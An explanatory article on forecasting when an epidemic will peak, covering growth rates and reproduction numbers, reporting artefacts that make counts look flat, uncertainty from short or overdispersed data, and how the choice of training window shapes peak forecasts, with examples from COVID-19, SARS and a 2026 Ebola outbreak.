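# Forecasting When an Epidemic Will Peak: Training Windows, Plateaus and the Record of Short-Term Extrapolation

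## What an epidemic turning point is and how it is forecast

The turning point, or peak, of an epidemic is the date on which new cases per day stop rising and begin a sustained fall. Forecasters often try to predict this date while cases are still climbing. A common method is to fit a mathematical curve or a time-series model to the last few weeks of reported cases and extend it until it turns down. Governments also announce peaks after the fact, but these announcements are partly forecasts because they imply that cases will not climb back past the old maximum. In September 2026 the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared that its Ebola outbreak had peaked in the third week of August, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak "under control" despite persistent risks* (2026). Four days later an epidemiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO) said it was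 "too early to confidently say we have passed a peak", according to allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Slows in Parts of DR Congo but Crisis Remains Severe* (2026).

### Daily counts and cumulative counts

The daily count is the number of new cases on one day. The cumulative count is the sum of all daily counts so far. The table covers ten days of an invented epidemic.

| Day | New cases | Change from the day before | Cumulative cases |
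|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | +6 | 26 |
| 3 | 24 | +8 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | +9 | 83 |
| 5 | 40 | +7 | 123 |
| 6 | 38 | −2 | 161 |
| 7 | 30 | −8 | 191 |
| 8 | 21 | −9 | 212 |
| 9 | 14 | −7 | 226 |
| 10 | 9 | −5 | 235 |

New cases peak on day 5. The cumulative count keeps rising to the end, but its shape changes on the same day. Its daily increases grow until day 5 and shrink from day 6, so a graph of the total steepens and then flattens. The point where a curve changes from steepening to flattening is its inflection point. In calculus notation, if C(t) is the cumulative count, the daily count is its derivative C′(t). The daily count peaks where the second derivative C″(t) changes from positive to negative, which is also the condition for the inflection point. Forecasters who fit S-shaped curves to cumulative totals, as in *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19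 outbreak severity* (2020), use this to find the day with the most new cases.

"Flattening" can therefore refer to daily counts or to the cumulative curve. If daily counts flatten at 40, the cumulative curve climbs in a straight line by 40 a day, and the epidemic has not begun to decline. If the cumulative curve flattens, daily counts are already falling. "Turning point" is also ambiguous, since Hsieh and Cheng (2006), in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, use it for both a peak and the trough between two waves. Only the peak matters for a forecast of decline. The number of active cases, meaning people who are currently ill, peaks later than daily new cases because it grows for as long as new cases outnumber recoveries and deaths.

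### Growth rate, reproduction number and plateau

The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in new cases per day. At a constant r, cases multiply by e^r each day and double every ln 2 / r days, so r = 0.05 means a doubling time of about 14 days. When r is small, it is close to the percentage rise per day, but the gap widens as r grows. A growth rate of 0.35, for example, is a daily rise of 42%, by the arithmetic in Plus' *The growth rate of COVID-19*.

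The reproduction number at time t, Rt, is the average number of people whom one case infects. The epidemic grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *The R value and growth rate* (2022), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), explains that Rt and the growth rate, r, are not interchangeable, because two diseases with a reproduction number of 2 can spread at very different speeds if one passes between people in days and the other in years. Estimating Rt therefore requires an assumption about the time between infections, whereas r can be estimated from the counts alone. Infections peak when r falls to zero and Rt falls to 1. Reported cases peak later because of the delay between infection and a test or hospital admission. According to UKHSA, a change in spread can take up to three weeks to appear in hospital data.

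A plateau is a period in which new cases neither clearly rise nor clearly fall, and it can end in either a rise or a fall. The threshold for calling an epidemic flat is a convention. UKHSA's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) described any epidemic with a doubling or halving time above 40 days as flat, which corresponds to a growth rate between about −1.7% and +1.7% a day. Even so, over three weeks, growth at the upper limit raises daily cases by 44%, and decline at the lower limit cuts them by 30%.

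### The parts of a forecast

Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, define a forecast as a quantitative statement about an event, outcome or trend that nobody has yet observed, conditional on existing data. Suppose a modeller fits a curve to the daily case counts from 1 to 30 June and extends it to 14 July. The training window is the span of past dates whose counts went into the fit, here 1 to 30 June. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the modeller had, here 30 June, even if the paper comes out in August. The horizon is the time from the origin to the predicted date, here 14 days. If the modeller expects between 80 and 150 cases on 14 July with 95% probability, that range is a 95% prediction interval, and about 95 of every 100 such intervals should contain the count later reported.

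A forecast differs from a scenario projection, which calculates what would happen under stated assumptions. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* that readers and authors confuse the two. For example, a chart of hospital admissions "without a lockdown" is a projection, so lower admissions after a government orders a lockdown do not prove it wrong.

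One possible forecast target is the date of the peak, which Lauer and colleagues define as the time when cases reach their maximum within a given season. Influenza seasons end, so the peak can be identified each spring. A new epidemic has no set end date, so its highest count so far may later be exceeded.

### The families of models

Growth curves, usually the logistic, Gompertz or Richards, are S-shaped formulas that modellers fit to the cumulative count. Time-series models extrapolate the pattern of recent counts. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors, while exponential smoothing averages past values, giving less weight to older ones. Transmission models represent the spread of infection. The SIR model moves people from susceptible to infectious to recovered. The renewal model weights recent infections by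 how infectious those people are now, adds them up and multiplies the sum by Rt to get today's infections.

These families of models differ in whether and how they produce a peak. A growth curve has exactly one inflection point, so a peak is built in before the curve is fitted to any data. The simpler time-series models have no built-in peak and roughly continue the latest level or trend. In an SIR model, cases peak when infection has used up enough of the susceptible population, or when the modeller lowers the transmission rate to represent an intervention. Lauer and colleagues write that statistical forecasts typically stay within trends already seen, while transmission models can depart from them, depending on the state of the simulated epidemic.

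### Who wants the date, and why

According to *Integrating Machine Learning with Hybrid and Surrogate Models to Accelerate Multiscale Modeling*, routine surveillance needs forecasts of cases one or two weeks ahead, while health services need the day and height of the peak to plan beds and staff. For vaccination, the date matters even more than the height, because doses given after the peak can prevent only the infections still to come. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, in which vaccine arrived late, *Vaccination against 2009 pandemic H1N1 in a population dynamical model of Vancouver* concluded that governments need a good estimate of the peak's timing before they choose a vaccination strategy.

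Officials asked for such forecasts during COVID-19. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed people from 46 countries who had taken part in policy discussions. Of the 123 who answered a question about which metrics were communicated, 79 (64%) named the epidemic peak, about as many as named the projected effect of interventions. A senior official in Iceland recalled using a university team's curves of expected admissions to justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and a modelling conference, so the share may be higher than among officials at large.

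In England, flu admissions reached 12.6 per 100,000 people in the week to 29 November 2026, already above the previous winter's peak of 10.5. Pagel (2026), in *Shaping up for a bad flu year in England*, had allowed a week earlier that the wave might just have come early, but took a more serious view after admissions rose from 9.0 in a single week. If the wave is only early, pressure on hospitals might ease early too, but if it is larger, admissions still have much further to rise.

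### Why next week's count is easier

Extrapolation assumes that a trend will continue, but an epidemic peaks when its growth trend ends. The date of the peak depends on how quickly growth slows. If an epidemic has 100 new cases today and a growth rate of 0.05 per day, and that rate falls by a fixed amount s each day, there will be 100 × exp(0.05t − st²/2) new cases after t days. New cases peak when the growth rate reaches zero, after 0.05/s days.

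| Daily fall in the growth rate (s) | New cases in 7 days | Days until the peak | New cases at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 126 | 10 | 128 |
| 0.002 | 135 | 25 | 187 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 50 | 349 |

The forecasts for next week differ by no more than 10%, which ordinary noise in daily reporting could easily hide, but the predicted peak dates differ by up to 40 days. A modeller can therefore have a good record of one-week forecasts and still know very little about when the epidemic will peak.

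In tests on synthetic epidemics, *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) found that several models with competitive point-by-point accuracy misjudged the peak. Errors in the growth dynamics accumulated over the forecast horizon and increased near the turning point. Models that overestimated growth predicted the peak too early, presumably because a faster simulated epidemic runs out of susceptible people sooner, and models that damped transmission too heavily predicted it too late.

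Some turns cannot be forecast from past case counts at all, because they result from a sudden change in transmission. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested a transmission model, a statistical model in which each case raises the chance of further cases, and a combination of the two on simulated data that stopped just before an abrupt rise in transmission. All three fitted the past reasonably well, but none anticipated the surge. The turn in that test was upward, but the same reasoning applies to any peak caused by a sudden change, because counts up to Tuesday contain no information about a restriction that starts on Wednesday. Forecasts can themselves prompt such restrictions. Lauer and colleagues describe how a forecast of a large outbreak can trigger an intervention that prevents it, so that the forecast looks wrong even though the public health response succeeded.

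### A peak, a pause or a slower rise

Forecasters usually start asking about an epidemic's peak when daily counts seem to have levelled off. A few weeks of such data could reflect a peak, a pause before a new rise, or growth that has only slowed.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) explain in *Predictability* why a slowdown is weak evidence of a coming peak. They added confinement to an SIR model, with people entering it at one rate and leaving it at another. Once a lockdown starts, the curve of infections bends downward whether or not the lockdown is strong enough. The growth rate then settles at a negative value if confinement brings the reproduction number below 1, and at a positive value if it does not. When they fitted the model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020, 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak and 74% led to slower growth without one. Spain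 tightened its lockdown the next day, and active cases peaked around 18 April. They argue that better reporting would not have made the date of the peak predictable, because a wide range of trajectories remained even when they used synthetic data without errors. However, only 3% of the fits to the synthetic data were wrong about whether the epidemic was under control.

The 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Toronto had two waves separated by a pause. Hsieh and Cheng fitted a Richards curve to the cases up to 24 April and estimated a final total of 144, with a 95% confidence interval of 142 to 146. This was almost exactly right for the first wave, but an undetected patient had already started a second, and the Toronto area ended with 249 cases. The interval was narrow because the curve fitted the first wave well, and it did not account for the chance of a second wave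 because the curve has only one peak.

When the data don't show clearly whether an epidemic has peaked, the choice of training window can decide the forecast. Imagine six weeks in which the average daily count is 50, 70, 90, 100, 102 and 98. A straight line fitted to all six weeks rises by about 10 a week and gives roughly 130 cases a day two weeks later. A straight line fitted to the last three weeks falls slightly and gives 97. Both lines use the same method on the same series of counts, so the modeller has decided between a continuing rise and a passed peak by choosing where the window begins. A growth curve, which must have a peak, would give a date for one from either window. Someone looking for a peak is also most likely to choose the last three weeks, because they look flat.

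## Checking whether daily counts have really levelled off

An infection enters a ministry's daily count only after the person falls ill, seeks care and gives a sample, and a laboratory tests it and reports the result. If one of these steps slows down or changes, the reported count can stay level while infections rise. Even when reporting is steady, chance can make a growing epidemic look flat for a week or two.

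### Laboratories at capacity

Confirmed cases per day equal the number of samples tested multiplied by test positivity, the share that test positive. A laboratory that can process 140 samples a day and finds a quarter of them positive will report 35 cases a day whether 140 samples arrive or 300. The signs of this limit are a daily number of tests stuck at the same maximum and a growing queue of untested samples. Positivity is more useful when the amount of testing changes. If the count holds at 35 a day while tests fall from 200 to 140, positivity has risen from 17.5% to 25%, and the steady count may only reflect the shortage of tests.

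In the DRC's Ebola outbreak, about a quarter of people tested were positive at the end of August 2026, and field teams had tested only 72% of suspected cases, according to Infection Control Today's *What Outbreak Metrics Can and Cannot Tell Us* (2026). Half of the positive results on 31 August came from people who had already died, so surveillance was finding many infections late. Early in the outbreak, the common Ebola tests did not detect the Bundibugyo strain that caused it (RTÉ, 2026).

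A modeller can ask how many samples are waiting to be tested, and can also check a series that avoids the testing backlog. For Italy's first COVID-19 wave, Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues (2020) considered intensive care occupancy the most reliable indicator in *Nowcasting COVID-19 Incidence Indicators During the Italian First Outbreak*, because national guidelines gave those patients priority for swabs and barely changed. But occupancy covers only the most severe cases and lags behind infections.

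### Cleared backlogs

When a laboratory catches up on delayed tests, old infections enter the data as new cases. The count jumps without a preceding rise and then drops, which looks like a peak. In June 2026 WHO (2026) attributed part of an increase of 220 confirmed Ebola cases in the DRC to a backlog of stored samples, and warned that newly reported cases were not necessarily new infections.

A spreadsheet used in England reached its maximum size, and the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October 2020 left out 15,841 Covid-19 cases, most of them from the latest days (Public Health England, 2020). The dashboard gave 6,968 new cases on 2 October, when it should have included another 4,786, and 22,961 on 4 October, when the backlog was added (Strathspey Herald, *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*). A curve fitted to those figures would have followed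 a lull and a jump caused by the file limit. The remedy is to count each case on the day the patient fell ill or gave the sample.

### Delays and incomplete recent days

Sorting cases by date of onset or sample always leaves the most recent days incomplete. Some of the people who fell ill yesterday will not appear in the data for another week, so the end of the curve bends down even in a growing epidemic. Statisticians call this right truncation, and they call the later filling-in of past days backfill.

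Counts by report date avoid the false dip, but they lag infections and blur their timing. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026), a modelling study of COVID-19 in four places, used a median of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and, for Tokyo, about 5.6 more from symptoms to report. A peak in infections there would therefore appear in the reported counts about a week and a half later. The delay can also change during an epidemic. In Hong Kong, the median from symptoms to report ranged from 3 to 9 days depending on the phase. If the delay grows by six days over four weeks, the reports from those 28 days cover only 22 days of onsets, and the daily count is about a fifth too low. In England, the seven-day average on 1 October 2020 was 8,688 by sample date but 6,260 by report date. According to John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily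 figures on new Covid-19 cases do – and don't – tell us*, the missing cases had widened the gap, but it had been growing through September as results took longer to come through.

Nowcasting estimates how many cases the incomplete days will have once all reports are in. In the simplest version, the modeller uses earlier weeks to work out what share of cases is reported within a given number of days, then divides the current counts by that share. The figures below are invented.

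| Days since onset | Cases reported so far | Usual share reported by now | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| 5 | 21 | 60% | 35 |
| 2 | 12 | 30% | 40 |

The raw counts fall by more than half, while the nowcast rises by a third. The latest nowcast figure is the least certain. Chance alone gives its 12 reports a standard deviation of about 3.5, or about 12 cases after dividing by 0.3, the assumed share of cases reported within two days. If reporting has slowed and that share is now only 20%, the estimate should be 60 cases instead of 40.

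Forecasters now often include a nowcasting step. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that collects daily estimates from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it, because genetic sequences can arrive weeks after the sample is taken. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that the forecasting models included a nowcasting step because every indicator was subject to later revision, but that the Christmas break biased some nowcasts upward.

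A more cautious choice is to drop the most recent days. New Zealand's report of 1 August 2025 used COVID-19 data only up to 27 July and influenza data only up to 19 July, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Its four-week influenza forecast therefore began 13 days before the report date. Neither choice removes the problem. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that delays make forecasts worse near turning points.

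### Weekday patterns

Clinics and laboratories often do less at weekends, so daily counts dip every seven days. The dips distort a fitted trend most when the window is not a whole number of weeks. Suppose an epidemic is flat, but the system reports 40 cases on each weekday and 20 on each weekend day. A straight line fitted to the 12 days from a Wednesday to the Sunday of the following week falls by about 2.5% a day, because the window includes two weekends and ends on one. A real epidemic growing by 2.5% a day, which doubles in four weeks, would look flat in the same window.

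Weekly sums remove the weekday pattern and lose little information. Nouvellet (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, rebuilt daily counts from weekly totals in 13 US states, and forecasts from the rebuilt counts were as good as those from the true daily data. A modeller who prefers daily counts can use whole weeks and include a separate effect for each weekday.

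### Changed case definitions

A health ministry decides who counts as a case, and it may change the definition during an outbreak. A narrower definition lowers the count overnight and can hide real growth for a while. A wider one produces a jump that may look like a peak once the count settles. In both cases the sudden change falls on the date of the new definition and usually appears in every district at once.

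China issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* estimated that three of the changes multiplied the share of infections detected by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2, or more than 80-fold in total. Much of the reported growth therefore came from the changing definition. The change of 12 February added more than 15,000 cases in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. The first study recalculated the curve as if the fifth version had applied throughout, and estimated 232,000 cases by 20 February, compared with the 55,508 reported. A modeller who lacks the data to do this can at least start the training window after the last change.

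### Districts that offset one another

A national count can stay flat while cases fall in one place and rise in another. For example, the total would barely change at first if district A had 20 cases a day, falling by 3% a day, and district B had 15, rising by 4%.

| Day | District A | District B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 14 | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| 28 | 9 | 46 | 55 |

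The total barely moves for four weeks and then climbs, as it must if neither district's growth rate changes, because the growing district makes up more and more of the total. In early November 2026, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) described slight declines in some areas but sustained high-level transmission overall, with 51 health zones still active.

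Plotting each district separately solves this problem, but district counts are smaller and noisier, so their trends are harder to read than the national one.

### How much growth a flat stretch can hide

If none of these artefacts is present and the counts still look level, the growth rates compatible with the data depend on the number of days and the number of cases. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out the same kind of problem for ecologists, who need to know how many surveys it takes to detect a rise or fall in abundance.

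Assume that the expected count changes at a constant growth rate r, and that the actual counts scatter around it with ordinary counting noise. Statisticians model such noise with the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. When counts are roughly level, the information they carry about r is the average daily count, m, multiplied by the sum of the squared distances of the days from the middle of the window. For n consecutive days that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, or nearly n³/12. The standard error of the fitted growth rate is one over the square root of the information:

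standard error ≈ √(12 / (m n³))

Confirmed Ebola cases in the DRC held at 35 a day through June 2026, then climbed to a peak of 127 in late July. For 14 days at 35 cases a day, m n³ is 35 × 14³ = 96,040, and the standard error of the growth rate is 0.011 per day. If the fitted growth rate is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.022 to +0.022 per day. At a growth rate of 0.022 per day, cases double in ln 2 / 0.022, or about 32 days. Two weeks of flat counts therefore cannot rule out growth to about 65 cases a day four weeks later.

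The table repeats the calculation for other window lengths, always at 35 cases a day, and adds a version in which the variance is five times the mean. The doubling times are the shortest consistent with the data.

| Days | Standard error, counting noise only | Doubling time not excluded | Standard error, variance five times the mean | Doubling time not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.032 | 11 days | 0.071 | 5 days |
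| 14 | 0.011 | 32 days | 0.025 | 14 days |
| 21 | 0.006 | 58 days | 0.014 | 26 days |
| 28 | 0.004 | 89 days | 0.009 | 40 days |

The variance of the estimated growth rate falls with the cube of the window's length, so doubling the window cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8, while doubling the number of cases cuts it by only 1.4. A single flat week is almost no evidence that cases have levelled off. With the noisier counts, it takes four weeks to exclude a doubling time shorter than 40 days, the threshold below which UKHSA no longer called an epidemic flat. In a district with 5 cases a day, 14 days of data cannot exclude a doubling time of 12 days, even if counting noise is the only noise.

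Weekly sums give the growth rate almost as precisely as daily counts. Two weekly totals of 245 cases yield a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.011 from the 14 daily counts.

The same standard error gives the probability that cases are still growing, which New Zealand's reports included for each disease. If the fit shows a decline of 1% a day over the 14 days, that probability is roughly 19% with counting noise alone and 34% with the larger variance. Either way, the standard error is a minimum, because the formula assumes complete counts, a constant growth rate, and a 14-day window that wasn't chosen because it looked flat.

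Surveys avoid reporting artefacts but are still subject to chance. In England, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2020) tested a sample of households and estimated 8,400 new infections a day for 18 to 24 September 2020, with a 95% interval of 6,500 to 10,700. The estimate for the week before had been 9,600, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. ONS saw limited evidence that infections were levelling off but said it was too early to tell, and an expert noted in a comment published by the Science Media Centre that the sample contained only 93 new infections in the latest fortnight. A week later, ONS estimated 17,200 new infections a day.

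### Overdispersion

Daily case counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. This can happen because a few people infect many others (superspreading) or because reporting is uneven. If the mean is 35 cases a day and the variance equals the mean, the standard deviation is about 6, so most days fall between 29 and 41. If the variance is five times the mean, the standard deviation is about 13, and a day with 22 cases can follow one with 48 without any change in the epidemic.

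The widely used software EpiEstim assumes that the variance of daily counts equals their mean. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the variance is larger, the true standard error is the reported one multiplied by the square root of the ratio of variance to mean. In the paper's simulations, 90% intervals contained the true reproduction number 82% of the time when the variance was 1.5 times the mean, and 50% of the time when it was six times the mean. By the paper's formula, a 95% interval that assumes the variance equals the mean contains the true value about 62% of the time when the variance is actually five times the mean.

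They also reanalysed influenza in the US military, COVID-19 in Austria and the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in Guinea. For Ebola, the Poisson intervals for the reproduction number rarely included 1, which implied confidence that the epidemic was growing or shrinking. The corrected intervals often included 1. *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models* (2020) similarly found that an overdispersed model fitted daily COVID-19 deaths better than a Poisson model and gave wider prediction intervals.

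The correction takes a few lines of code. After fitting the trend, the modeller squares the gap between each day's actual and fitted count, divides it by the fitted count, adds up the results and divides the total by n − 2. The modeller then multiplies the standard error by the square root of this ratio. The ratio is uncertain in a short window, and Němcová and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still slightly too narrow with 7 days of data, though less so with 14. A weekday pattern that the model ignores raises the ratio and can make intervals too wide. They acknowledge that excessive caution may slow decisions, but an interval that is too narrow can lead officials to relax measures while cases are still growing.

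### What smoothing does to the date of a turn

Many published charts show a seven-day average, usually plotted on the last of the seven days. Each day this average changes by a seventh of the difference between that day's count and the count a week earlier, so it keeps rising until a day's count falls below the one a week before. If cases climb by 5 a day to 100 and then fall by 5 a day, the average peaks three days late, at 91. It also stays above 88 for five days, so a sharp peak looks like a short plateau. Plotting the average on the middle day removes the lag, but then the line stops three days before the latest data.

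Backlogs are more misleading in a smoothed series. If a laboratory adds 150 old cases on one day, the seven-day average rises by 21, stays up for a week and drops by 21 on the eighth day, even though nothing has changed in the epidemic. Estimates of Rt also lag. Infection Control Today calculated Rt for the DRC outbreak over 14-day windows, so each estimate describes, on average, the situation about a week before its window ends. The lag behind infections is longer still because many methods ignore the delay between infection and report, which biases them most around interventions, according to Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*.

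The fit and its standard error should also use the unsmoothed counts, with the seven-day average kept for the chart. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, so they scatter much less than independent counts and make a flat stretch look far more certain than it is.

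## Choosing the training window

After checking the counts, the modeller chooses the first and last day of the training window. The last day is usually the latest one with complete data. The first day is a freer choice, and modellers have used windows from two days to five months long. A short window picks up recent changes quickly but gives a noisy trend. A long window gives a steadier trend but may average over periods when the epidemic behaved differently. *Small Area Estimation of Case Growths for Timely COVID-19 Outbreak Detection* (She, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

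### Starting where the counts look stable

Modellers often start the window where the counts begin to look stable, so that the fit describes the current phase of the epidemic. This makes sense if they know when the phase began from something other than the counts, such as the date of a lockdown. But if they pick the start by looking at the chart, they choose days with little growth, so the fit shows little growth too. Such a forecast isn't evidence that cases have levelled off, because the modeller assumed they had when choosing the data.

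Selection also affects when people make forecasts. A modeller who waits for a fortnight with a level or falling trend before forecasting the peak will often find one even if the epidemic never slowed. Suppose an epidemic grows by 2% a day throughout and the variance of the daily counts is five times their mean. If the first fortnight averages 35 cases a day, the standard error of the fitted daily growth rate is 0.025, so the fitted trend has a 21% chance of being level or falling. That chance drops to about 15% by the third fortnight because the counts have grown, but the chance that at least one of the three looks level or falling is about 45%.

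In June 2026, a training window that began where the DRC's Ebola counts looked stable would have led to a forecast of about 35 cases a day, a quarter of the number reported at the late July peak. Infection Control Today later estimated that Rt stayed at or above 1 from mid-June to mid-July.

### One series of counts, three forecasts

Suppose that cases rise by 8% a day from day 1 until they reach 100 on day 15, then stay at 100 until day 28. A modeller fits a parabola to the logarithm of the daily counts by least squares. Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A parabola is the simplest curve that allows the growth rate to change, and along it the rate changes by the same amount every day.

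The table shows the results for three training windows, with fitted values inside each window and forecasts after it.

| Day | Actual cases | Parabola fitted to days 1–28 | Fitted to days 15–28 | Fitted to days 1–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 32 | – | 34 |
| 8 | 58 | 61 | – | 58 |
| 15 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 22 | 100 | 104 | 100 | 171 |
| 28 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 272 |
| 42 | unknown | 38 | 100 | 799 |
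| 56 | unknown | 6 | 100 | 2,346 |

The parabola fitted to all 28 days peaks on day 22, which is 7.4 days after the first flat day. It predicts 38 cases a day two weeks after the data end and 6 a day two weeks later. The parabola fitted only to the flat days predicts no change, and the one fitted only to the growth days predicts continued growth.

The 28-day fit confirms that growth slowed, but it is no evidence that cases will fall. It accounts for 99% of the variance in the logarithms of the counts and stays within 10% of the actual counts. At 100 cases a day, 10% is about one standard deviation of counting noise. Even with that noise, the downward curvature would be about six standard errors from zero.

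The projected fall occurs because a parabola's growth rate can only change steadily. The actual rate dropped once, from 0.077 to zero on day 15, but the fit spreads that drop over the whole window as a decline of about 0.005 a day. The fitted rate starts at 0.11 on day 1 and reaches −0.03 by day 28, although the counts have not fallen. After the data end, it keeps declining at the same pace and reaches −0.10 by day 42.

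The forecast of no change is also less reliable than it looks, because real counts scatter. A parabola fitted to 14 level but noisy days bends down about half the time and up the other half. With counting noise alone at 100 cases a day, 95% of its forecasts for day 42 fall between about 22 and 445 cases.

### Why the date depends on the window

For a window with equal halves, the date of the fitted peak has a simple formula. Let t be the time in days since growth stopped, so that the window runs from t = −L to t = L, and let r be the earlier growth rate. Measured from the flat level, the logarithm of the count is rt before t = 0 and zero afterwards. A single expression covers both halves:

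y = (r/2)(t − |t|)

The best-fitting parabola to a difference is the difference of the best-fitting parabolas. For t that is t itself. For |t|, which is symmetric around zero, it has the form a + bt². Treating time as continuous, the least-squares slope b is the covariance of |t| and t² over the window divided by the variance of t²:

b = (L³/4 − L³/6) / (L⁴/5 − L⁴/9) = (L³/12) / (4L⁴/45) = 15/(16L)

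The constant a is the mean of |t| minus b times the mean of t², or L/2 − (15/(16L)) × L²/3 = 3L/16. The fitted parabola is therefore

(r/2)(t − 15t²/(16L) − 3L/16)

Its slope is zero where 1 = 15t/(8L), so the peak is at t = 8L/15.

The growth rate r multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the date of the fitted peak. The peak falls just past the middle of the flat stretch whether cases had been growing by 2% a day or by 20%. When each half of the window lasts 7, 14 or 21 days, the peak comes 3.7, 7.5 or 11.2 days after growth stopped. Summing over separate days instead of treating time as continuous moves the peak about a tenth of a day earlier, which is why the table's window gives 7.4 days.

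Perversely, the faster cases grew before levelling off, the faster the forecast declines. In the example, where cases level off at 100, the parabola gives 61 cases on day 42 if earlier growth was 4% a day, 38 if it was 8%, and 16 if it was 16%. The last 14 counts are identical in all three versions.

The fitted peak date also moves later as the plateau continues. If cases are still at 100 on day 35 and the modeller refits from day 1, the peak moves from day 22 to day 25. After another flat week, it moves to day 29. Each update would place the peak in the past and forecast an imminent steep fall.

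### Belgian hospitals in 2020 and 2021

Absil, Diao and Diallo (2021), in *Assessment of COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts from a simplified SIR model*, measured how much the window's position matters, using the daily number of COVID-19 patients in Belgian hospitals from March 2020 to May 2021. Their model has two constant parameters and tracks only two quantities, the patients in hospital and the people still liable to need admission. They fitted it to successive 14-day periods and compared each forecast with data from the following 60 days.

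Each forecast's score was its average error divided by the average change in patient numbers from one day to the next. A score of 1 means the forecast missed by about as much as the count normally changes in a day. The score was around 10 for most training periods and 100 or more for some, but it fell to about 1 for periods around the first peak.

Even there, small shifts in the window changed the forecast error. Three slightly different training periods near the first peak scored 3.16, 0.77 and 1.15, corresponding to average errors of 27%, 7% and 8%. A modeller at the time could not have known which of the three to choose.

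Absil and colleagues trace the pattern to the parameter that governs new admissions. Before the peak, the data give a poor estimate of it. If the estimate is too high, the fit compensates with too small a pool of people at risk, and the forecast peak comes too early and too low. If the estimate is too low, the peak comes too late and too high. After the peak, new admissions are fewer than departures, so errors in the parameter hardly affect the forecast. For most training periods, a plain exponential curve did about as well as the model, which was clearly better only around the peak.

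Absil and colleagues then wrote a rule to find the good window automatically without using later data. It smooths the series with a centred 15-day average, waits until the highest smoothed value is a week old, and takes the date of that value as the peak. The window runs from 7 days before the peak to 14 days after. The rule scored 0.70 for Belgium as a whole but 14.07 for France. The median score was 3.15 across the Belgian provinces and 8.50 across the French departments, where the worst score was 90.

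The rule cannot forecast a peak because it needs two weeks of data from after the peak. It forecasts the decline, and because the model allows only one peak, the forecast would fail if a second wave came within the 60 days.

### Refitting with different end dates

Other groups kept the start of the window fixed and moved its end. For China's first wave, *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) fitted a growth curve to data ending on six dates from 23 January to 17 February 2020 and simulated 500 epidemics from each fit. With data from before the inflection point, the simulated epidemics covered a very wide range, though it included what later happened. The range narrowed sharply once the data extended past that point. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) likewise found that estimates of the final size of Chinese outbreaks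 settled soon after the inflection point. The forecasts therefore became reliable at about the time the peak was visible in the data.

*On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) fitted logistic curves to Italian data over three successive intervals in spring 2020, and the estimated date and height of the peak both shifted. The fits for southern regions such as Puglia had not stabilised, possibly because the epidemic had started later there. Fan (2022), in *Data-driven approach to early estimate the inflection points of infected cases*, reports that time-series models for Saxony, Germany, could estimate an inflection point immediately, but only after a turning point was present.

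Bao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *PECAIQR*, refitted a transmission model to daily COVID-19 deaths in US counties. For New York City, they used data ending on different dates between 5 April and 25 May 2020. Forecasts made after the peak were stable. The 5 April forecast gave the right date for the peak but far too few deaths. Starting the fit from parameter values taken from early Italian outbreaks made the predicted height more accurate but the date less accurate. Several sets of parameters fit the data from before the peak, so the forecast depended partly on the starting values.

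The most successful of these refits concerns Italy's second wave. Parolini, Dede' and colleagues (2021), in *SUIHTER*, fitted a model with seven groups, including undetected infections and intensive care patients, to data ending on 9, 18 and 23 November and 3 December 2020. All four fits produced peaks in the numbers of people isolated at home, in hospital and in intensive care, even where those numbers were still rising when the data ended. But the model could not predict a peak correctly from data that stopped more than 30 days before it. A parabola fitted to the last 10 days did much worse than the model. The successful forecasts also assumed that the recent change in transmission would continue in a straight line. Transmission had been falling as Italy tightened its restrictions, so extending that trend led towards a peak.

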